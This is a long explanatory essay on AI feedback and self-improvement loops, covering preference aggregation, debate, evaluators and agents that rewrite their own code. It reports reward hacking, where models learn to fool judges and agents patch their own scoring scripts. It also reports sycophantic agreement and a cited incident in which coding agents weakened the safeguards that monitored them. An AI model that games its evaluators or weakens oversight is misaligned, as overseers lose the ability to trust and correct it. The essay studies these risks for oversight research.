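These are worst cases. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier research, have since shown that ordinary cases are milder. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF is nearly optimal for average usefulness when the compared answers resemble what the generator writes, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is another reason to collect fresh comparisons of the current model's own answers. But average usefulness can be high even when the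 results are bad for a minority.

### Keeping more than one preference

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and treats training as a game between two generators. It looks for a generator whose answers are preferred at least half the time against any opponent's. If one answer beats every other, the solution always gives that answer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if three answers form a cycle, the solution has to mix all three. For the leaflet, it would produce each draft a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues showed that this method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without a limit on drift. However, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers the population as a whole, not groups within it.

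A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons in which raters had chosen the more helpful reply half the time and the more harmless reply the other half. They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. A model that predicted a range and used the low end as its score did so in 13%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66% compared with 68%. When the same model used the average of the range instead, it scored the harmful reply higher in 32% of pairs, so the improvement came from using the low end.

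Other methods learn separate rewards for groups or individuals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one that places users and answers in a shared space, much as political scientists place voters on a spectrum, and can adapt to a new user from a few examples. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation. Personalisation suits choices such as whether to answer with a checklist or a story. It is riskier when a user wants to hear something false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a model given a profile of the user was more likely to agree inappropriately. Personalisation also can't settle the wording of a law or a public sign, which has to be the same for everyone.

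Builders could also collect more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of preferences in a population but one cannot. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose to estimate how strongly they feel. In its mathematical model, enough of this data identifies the option with the highest average value. However, real raters may also be slow because an answer is long or they are interrupted.

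The public can also discuss principles before anyone trains a model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites an early example, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to align a language model in 2023. Discussion can change people's minds and reveal compromises that separate votes would not. But as Halpern and colleagues note, writing a constitution also involves combining preferences, and someone still has to decide what happens when two of its principles conflict.

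### What loops do to writing

Preference training can reduce variety in two ways. A small drift penalty amplifies moderate preferences, and Borda counts favour broadly acceptable answers. Draft B overtook A partly by beating its own paraphrase, and a bland draft can likewise beat a distinctive one that some readers love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the classic criticism of the Borda rule, but the criticism doesn't establish how much the rule affects what trained models write.

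There is more direct evidence on revision. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had nine models translate literary texts in seven language pairs and then revise the translations for up to four rounds. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 100, and people assessed some of them. For DeepSeek-V3, three of the revision prompts changed the scores as follows:

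| Prompt | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the translation | +3.6 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Improve the text as prose | −0.8 | −3.8 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| Correct errors of meaning | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 |

(The overall score is calculated separately, not averaged from the others.) Human judgements showed the same pattern. In direct comparisons, 98% preferred the revised version for fluency, but preferences were much more mixed on whether it conveyed the original meaning.

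Tan and colleagues conclude that the models did not find and repair errors as a human editor would. The models did not concentrate their edits on the passages where they were least confident, and they improved the text's naturalness in the new language more than its faithfulness to the source. The strength of the revising model limited the final quality. The revisions seem to have moved each translation towards what the revising model would have written itself. Wu and colleagues likewise report that repeated editing moves abstracts towards a form that the model tends to produce.

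Smoothing awkward sentences is mostly harmless in a manual, but in fiction the awkwardness may be deliberate, and smoothing it would still count as an improvement in fluency. If many writers use the same model to revise their drafts, their work will probably also become more alike, even if readers prefer each revision.

### Judging research before doing it

A research proposal can be objectively sound or unsound, but running the experiments to find out can take months. A loop that generates research ideas therefore needs an evaluator that can reject bad ones early. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on this task. A model extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results, from each of 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Reviewers' soundness scores served as labels, giving 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

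With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. A stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

| Prompt | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% | 63% |
| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 72% |

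Of all the proposals, 58% were sound. Filtering with the ordinary prompt raised that share by only five percentage points. The strict prompt raised it by 14 points but rejected nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4 was the best judge with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the strict prompt, approving 66% of sound proposals and 28% of unsound ones.

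The reviewers had seen the full papers, so some of their marks may reflect results that the models couldn't see. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals using the same information as the models. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The benchmark also leaves out proposals with middling marks, which are probably harder to judge, and it tests only whether an experiment could test its hypothesis, not whether the question is worth answering.

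### Stopping without an optimum

A loop doesn't need a best answer if it has a standard for a good enough one. Suppose each group of readers would accept either of its top two drafts of the leaflet. Two thirds of readers would then accept any of the drafts, so a loop that stops at the first draft with that much support would stop immediately. It can't go in circles because it compares each draft with a fixed standard instead of with the previous draft. For a eulogy, the writer might require that nothing in it is false and that the widow would be willing to hear it read aloud, then choose freely among the drafts that pass.

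A fixed number of rounds is a reasonable limit when even that standard is unclear. When GPT-5.2 revised its translations sentence by sentence, its scores after rounds one to four were 1.3, 2.3, 1.8 and 2.0 points above the first version's, so two rounds were enough. Waiting for the text to stop changing is less dependable. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rephrase text repeatedly, and some sequences kept drifting while others entered short cycles. The loop should save every version, because people may not like the last one most.

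Offering several drafts lets the user choose. The drafts should differ in ways that matter, as a checklist, an explanation and a story would, because three revisions of the same draft may differ only in wording. Contrasting drafts especially help users who are still working out their criteria. Like the experts who used AlphaEvolve, a writer may discover a requirement only when a draft breaks it. For example, they may realize that a eulogy should be less frank only after reading a frank one.

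The model can also ask questions. Asking who will read a leaflet may settle the choice between two versions faster than ten rounds of revision. A question can also show that the request itself is mistaken. Before improving the letter about the energy bill, the model could ask what customers keep phoning about. The answer might be a line on the bill, which someone with the authority to change the bill would still have to fix.

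A program can still check the parts of the leaflet that have right answers, such as the legal deadline, the telephone number and the length, so people only have to argue about the rest.

### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

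In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one of the statements and answered the participant's questions.

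| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is a modest score. The debate group also started well below 50%, and random changes of mind would have moved it towards 50%. Another set of participants rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate. Random changes of mind can't explain that rise, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When those participants then discussed the question in small groups, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 62.2%. Combining separate votes gave the best results. Confidence was informative too, since judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time.

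Model judges benefited less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the small model Gemma 3 4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other changes were small or could have been due to chance. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, an outnumbered judge switched to the majority's side more often when it was right (25.8% of the time) than when it was wrong (17.7%). In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, outnumbered judges switched more often when they were wrong, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A builder who uses a panel of models is therefore better off mixing them, or counting their votes without a discussion.

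In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a model judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. Debate led to better verdicts than hearing only the proposer in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement, so a builder can save money by using a single critique.

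Debate can also supply the reward during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The Flash model both wrote the solutions and criticised them. If the judge gave a solution a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a builder without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

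The critic could also exploit the judge's bias toward length. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

All three experiments used questions with known answers, so they show that debate can help when an answer is hard to check, but not that it helps people who want different things. One model could make the best case for the checklist and another for the story, and the charity might choose more thoughtfully after reading both, but tenants and landlords could follow every argument and still prefer different leaflets.

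## Who builds the loop, and how much of it models can build

A debate can show a housing charity what it would give up with each version of its leaflet, but someone at the charity still has to choose one. Every loop rests on decisions like this, and several groups of people usually share them. Models now take part in most of the work:

| Job | Who usually does it | What models now do |
|---|---|---|
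| Set the target | The developer or its customer | Suggest next steps and smaller goals |
| Write tests and build environments | Engineers | Write tests, practice problems and training code |
| Write rubrics | Experts in the subject | Draft criteria and repair weak ones |
| Compare answers | Paid raters | Compare answers using written principles |
| React to answers | Users, whose ratings the company logs | Predict which answers users would like |
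| Check the evaluator | The developer's staff or outside auditors | Search training logs for reward hacking |

These people often work for different organisations and see only their own part of the loop. A rater who slightly prefers the friendlier reply can't see how far training will amplify that preference, and a user who clicks a thumbs-up may not know that the click could become training data.

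Chen and colleagues sort loops by who validates the improvement. In the first kind, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal does the grading, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In the third, a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the research they surveyed uses the second kind, where people no longer grade answers but still choose or build the grader.

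### From an expert interview to a scoring rule

Suppose a company wants to train a model to do a credit analyst's work at a bank. It needs an environment, and building one might go as follows (the task and all its figures are invented):

1. **Interview.** An engineer asks an experienced analyst what the job involves and where beginners go wrong. The analyst suggests checking whether a borrower has kept a promise to hold its net debt, which is debt minus cash, at or below 3.5 times its yearly earnings. Beginners often miss a clause that lets the borrower add restructuring costs back to its earnings, but only up to $5 million.
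2. **Materials.** Together they write a loan agreement and a set of accounts. The borrower has $400 million of debt, $40 million of cash, $100 million of earnings and $9 million of restructuring costs.
3. **Tools.** The engineer gives the model a spreadsheet and a document reader, and keeps the answer somewhere the model can't reach.
4. **Reference answer.** The analyst works out that net debt is $360 million and adjusted earnings are $105 million. The ratio is 3.43, so the borrower has kept its promise.
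5. **Scoring rule.** The engineer turns this answer into a program that marks attempts.

The simplest program would check only the verdict. The engineer tests this idea on the two likeliest mistakes, and on a second version of the task with $10 million more debt:

| Restructuring costs | Ratio with $400m debt | Verdict | Ratio with $410m debt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3.60 | Broken | 3.70 | Broken |
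| Added up to the $5m limit (correct) | 3.43 | Kept | 3.52 | Broken |
| Added in full | 3.30 | Kept | 3.39 | Kept |

In each version, one of the mistakes leads to the right verdict. The engineer therefore gives 70% of the marks for a ratio within 0.01 of the reference, 10% for the verdict and 20% for quoting the relevant clause, which a judge model checks. A second analyst then solves the task without seeing the reference answer, because a disagreement would suggest the loan agreement is ambiguous. Finally, the engineer runs a few models on the task to make sure they sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

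Most of the knowledge in this environment comes from the interview and the reference answer. An engineer who didn't know about the $5 million limit would have built a program that rewards the beginner's mistake, and training would have reinforced it thousands of times.

### The market for expert work

Developers buy much of this work from outside firms. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, the data company behind several of the rubric experiments. In September 2025, TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

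Investors valued Mercor, which recruits professionals such as lawyers, doctors and bankers for this work, at $10 billion in October 2025. The company said then that it paid its more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. These figures, which are Mercor's own, imply roughly 17,600 paid hours a day, or about 35 minutes per contractor, so most of the contractors can't have had close to full-time work.

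Raters without scarce professional skills earn far less. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that raters in the United States who checked Google's AI answers for the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, or $21 for those with more specialised knowledge. Some said their deadlines had become much shorter and they had to judge answers on subjects they didn't know. These conditions also affect the quality of the feedback, because rushed raters are less likely to check facts.

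### Evaluators that models write

Models can already write most of the parts that these firms sell. GPT-4 wrote its own tests in the Reflexion experiments, although some wrong programs passed them. Models also write practice problems for self-play, apply written principles in constitutional AI, and learn to find flaws through self-trained verification.

Experts approved nearly all of a sample of RefineBench's rubric criteria, most of which models had drafted from reference answers. But the experts judged only the criteria they were shown, and a rubric whose criteria are all sensible can still have too few penalties for false claims, as in the medical training runs. A model that drafts from a good reference answer also relies on the judgement of whoever wrote that answer.

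*EvoTrainer* (2026) automates diagnosis as well. After each training run, the system examines the scores, logs and sample attempts, infers what went wrong and plans the next run. It also revises its diagnostic tools, so if a reward turns out to be fragile, it can add a check for the same fault.

Choosing among improvements seems to be harder for models than proposing them. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used public trading data to track agents that write themselves notes and skills as they gain experience. The agents proposed updates that would have helped substantially on new cases, but the ones they adopted were consistently less effective. A better evaluator could therefore have improved these agents by selecting more effective updates from those they had already proposed.

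### An agent that rewrites its own code

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a loop that improves a research agent. The system, AIDE² from the company Weco AI, leaves the weights of its models alone and changes the code around them, which controls what the agent tries next and what it remembers. Each round has four steps:

1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a rewrite of the best one.
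2. The rewritten agent works on a fixed set of tasks, such as training a model or speeding up an algorithm, with a fixed budget in dollars for each. It sees a public score for every attempt.
3. A program scores its final solution to each task on private data that the agent never sees.
4. The rewrite replaces the previous best version if its average private score is higher.

If x̂_t is the solution that agent a submits for task t, its grade is

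g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_t(x̂_t)

where T is the number of tasks and r_t is the private score. The fixed budget means that an agent can't raise its grade by spending more, and the private data means that it gains nothing from tricks that work only on the public score.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

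The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread its entire history at every step. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the outside benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same money can buy more attempts.

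The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four outside benchmarks. One tested weather forecasting, which had played no part in the selection. The improvement was not steady, since an earlier version did better than the final one on two of the four.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking. The agents sped up small programs for graphics chips, and the researchers put those programs into real training code to check whether they still ran faster. The rate of hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-designed production agent. The difference between the final agent and the production agent is about three of the 38 test cases, so it is weaker evidence than the fall during the run.

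In one of the rewrites, the agent changed an evaluation by adding a patch to stop a task's scoring script from crashing whenever a single test case failed. The repair appears to have been honest, but an agent that can patch its scoring could also do so dishonestly, so a person should review such changes separately. The agent also invented a safeguard that penalized suspiciously high scores, but it never changed which solution the agent chose. Srikanth and colleagues find the evolved code hard to interpret and can't tell which parts matter.

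Finally, they tested whether the improved agent was also better at improving agents, by having a version from the middle of the run control the outer loop. After 50 steps, the average grade over three runs was 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The evolved agent seemed to reach this level sooner, but three runs are too few to show this, and more would have been very expensive.

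People chose the tasks, wrote the private scoring, set the rule for accepting a rewrite, and built the production agent that ran the outer loop. Within those limits, the loop did engineering work that would otherwise have needed specialists.

### A training loop that stopped trusting its own score

A-Evolve-Training is the system mentioned near the beginning that changed its policy when its internal score became misleading. In the paper of the same name, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 30-billion-parameter model for a public competition on logic puzzles. Eight identical agents worked in each round. One measured how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven changed the training data or settings, ran the training and reported the results. Another agent then rewrote the instructions for the next round.

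| Round | Internal score | Competition score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Starting recipe written by people |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better basic settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combining improvements and measuring noise |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | More training on the weakest subject |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalancing the subjects |

In the third round, the agents raised the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the competition score hardly changed. When they then gave equations less weight, the internal score on equations fell but the competition score did not. In the fourth round, the agents were instructed to make changes that might lower the internal score while raising the competition score. The final model came eighth out of about 4,000 entries, 0.01 points behind the best human entry.

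The agents ran the trials that exposed the problem, but people had told them which score to trust. Fixed rules, which the agents could read but not edit, made the competition score authoritative and required them to watch the gap between the two scores. The reversal, which Shi and colleagues present as a discovery by the loop, is therefore good evidence that models can notice when a proxy fails if they have a trusted measure to compare it with. It is much weaker evidence that they could tell which of two conflicting scores to trust.

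The loop also used the public leaderboard after every round, so the competition score was no longer a held-out evaluation, and selection may have inflated it slightly. The result comes from one campaign on one benchmark. The system also trained models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there were no human entries of that size for comparison, so those runs show only that the loop can operate at that scale.

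Small gains in such experiments need to be compared with chance variation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, repeatedly tested an unchanged agent on 40 coding tasks, and its score moved by 5, 7.5 and 12.5 points in different runs. A loop could therefore show a ten-point gain on this test without improving the agent. With one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, the improvement exceeded chance variation in seven of nine comparisons. No method's improvement exceeded it in every run with all three models tested.

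### Which research tasks agents finish

AI companies use agents for much of their own research, where the work is less tidy than in a competition. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimates of how often its agents finish delegated tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
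|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better delegation could explain part of the rise.

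OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled, but that the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

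Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labour. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task of making a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

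In a more open-ended project, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The result of such supervision falls between a floor, the weak model's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80% (invented values), those results would be scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

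Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A judge that knew how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. This doesn't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. The judge was also a Claude model. The increase still suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step within a project.

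Models look less capable on ordinary office work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### What people still have to supply

These results leave room for three views about how much of the loop needs people.

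#### People have to supply the signal

On this view, an evaluator is useful only because it represents what people want. Chen and colleagues describe every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. Only people's preferences determine whether a eulogy is too frank or a leaflet too long, so a model that grades such work can only imitate the human judgements it has learned from, and training against it will drive the answers towards cases where the imitation fails. Only fresh human judgements can reveal these failures. In an interview with Latent Space, members of OpenAI's evaluation team also asked for more human judgement, in the form of coding tests in which people who know the field judge the quality of the work.

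But people are poor at evaluating answers on subjects they don't know. Raters reward confident mistakes and agreeable replies. A Lean proof is better evidence for a theorem than the approval of a hundred readers. People also don't have to mark every answer, since a thousand careful human judgements might be enough to test a judge model that then marks a million answers.

#### Models can build evaluators where reality corrects them

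Others argue that an evaluator needs evidence from the world more than it needs human judgment. A bad test written by a model will eventually accept a program that crashes, and the crash doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. AIDE² could improve at weather forecasting because measurements of the weather exist, and A-Evolve-Training could detect that its internal score was misleading because the competition provided a second score. Where such evidence arrives quickly, models can write an evaluator and then write a better one when it fails.

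Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) what would happen without that contact. In a closed system, a model learns only from what it produces itself, while an observer outside judges whether it is improving. Schaul argues that such a system could in principle master any ability, given three conditions:

- The feedback has to be informative enough and has to match what the observer wants.
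- The system's experience has to cover enough of the possible material.
- The system needs enough capacity and computing power.

Schaul treats the last condition as a practical matter and expects the other two, feedback and coverage, to be the difficult ones. The failures in earlier sections fit this well. A majority vote that rewards a common mistake violates the feedback condition, and a model that has stopped producing rare solutions violates the coverage condition. As a remedy, Schaul proposes having the model play many "language games", each with its own rules and scoring. This makes feedback plentiful, but the scores still have to match what the observer wants, and a system with no outside contact cannot check whether they do.

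Reality can also be slow, as with tests of a diet, or silent, as with the wording of a eulogy.

#### Models can do everything except choose the goal

Anthropic's account of its own work comes close to this view. Its engineers supply the goal and "no longer need to supply the method", although Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. The best argument for the view is how much of the work models now do. In the project on weak supervision, the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and interpreted the results.

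The line is not entirely clear, because people in that project also wrote the scoring rubric. A one-sentence goal leaves most of the target for someone else to define. "Better supervision" alone would not have defined success for the agents, and a different rubric might have led them to a different method. In the finance example, the goal was to train a model to do an analyst's work, and the $5 million limit was added only through the interview and the scoring rule.

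Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research directions into two problems: predicting which direction will produce results, and deciding what deserves evaluation. A model can learn to make the predictions from experience, since the results eventually arrive, but no result can settle what deserves evaluation. Anthropic suspects that good research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. That may well be true of predicting results. But deciding what deserves evaluation also depends on whose purposes the work should serve. Even a very capable model wouldn't settle that question, and the people affected have a claim to decide it whether or not they are better at it.

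All three views seem right about some tasks. Models can build much of the loop for software and mathematics, while people have to keep supplying judgements for writing and advice. In both cases, someone has to be accountable for the loop's target.

### Whether the gains build on one another

If agents improve the research that produces better agents, progress could speed up by itself. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement, which needs a loop that runs without outside help, makes each improvement larger than the last and loses nothing in the process. Lambert expects friction at each of these points and progress that is closer to linear than exponential.

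Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds ten points and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.5, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If r is 1, progress is steady, and it accelerates only if r is above 1. The test that put an evolved version of AIDE² in charge of its own loop was meant to find out whether r exceeds 1, but it was inconclusive. In A-Evolve-Training, the competition score rose by 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and then 0.01, but if the remaining puzzles were harder, gains would have shrunk anyway as the score neared the top of the leaderboard.

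Lambert's main reason is that agents are good at improving one number, while building a useful model means balancing many. A model with a lower error on a test may not be more useful, and most of the difficulty in the last stages of training is in gaining the final 1–3% without damaging other abilities. Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

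John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a related reason to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Research gets stuck wherever models have worse judgement than people or can't check themselves well enough, so a model that writes vastly more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive. The effect is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of a project that agents take over, and let c be the time people spend briefing and checking them, as a fraction of the time the work would have taken without agents. The people can then get through

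1 / ((1 − s) + s·c)

times as many projects. If agents take over 80% of the work and need no checking, this is 5. If checking takes a quarter of the original time, it is only 2.5. Raising the agents' share to 95% gives 20 without checking and 3.5 with it. Anthropic argues that gains will compound even if models never learn good taste, because people will spend their time on the few per cent of the work that sets the direction. That holds if checking becomes cheap, which again depends on the evaluator.

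Some acceleration has occurred since Lambert wrote in March 2026. According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of this. That is evidence against the idea that friction cancels the gains. But it doesn't show that the rate will keep rising, and Lambert expected gains on clearly defined tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, by Hao Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that some systems have improved how they produce their next updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

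### Who answers for a wrong evaluator

Suppose the finance environment had left out the $5 million limit, and a bank using the trained model had missed a broken promise and lost money. Each party could blame another, because the analyst forgot to mention the clause, the engineer didn't ask about it, a data firm sold the environment, the developer trained the model on it, and the bank relied on the result.

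Responsibility for a faulty model seems to start with the developer, because it can test the finished model and decide not to release it. The developer can still hold its suppliers responsible for faulty work, and a bank using the model shares the blame if it ignores a clear warning. Having a judge model do the grading doesn't change this, since a model can't compensate the bank or lose a licence.

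Builders sometimes find their own mistakes. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of coding ability, and later reported that the test had serious design faults and that models had been exposed to the material during training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI concluded that the scores were no longer a useful measure of ability and told others to stop relying on them. A builder should always audit its own loop because it has the logs and knows where to look.

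Whoever builds a loop shouldn't be its only auditor. People who forgot a requirement when they wrote the tests will probably forget it again when they review them, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to accept favourable results. Using the same models to do the work and judge it adds another problem, because judges can favour their own work. When Anthropic reports how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks, a Claude judge decides what counts as success. Claude's ratings also contribute to the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Having people or another company's model mark a sample would make such figures more convincing.

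Agents may also interfere with the checks. EconoTimes reports, citing an OpenAI incident report from October 2026, that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. One simple precaution is to let agents read the rules but not change them, as in A-Evolve-Training. Builders can protect tests, monitors and logs in the same way.

Outside auditors have caught weaknesses that remained after a company's own review. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence about risk. But auditors depend on the company for access. In the October assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most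 informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal, so readers at least know that they can't check the reasoning themselves.

Anthropic has since said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. How much this achieves will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish and whether the company can dismiss them for unwelcome findings.

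Most loops are far too small for any of this. The programmer with the median function could ask a colleague to write five more tests without looking at the first five. A colleague who had never seen the code might well check whether the input list was still in its original order.
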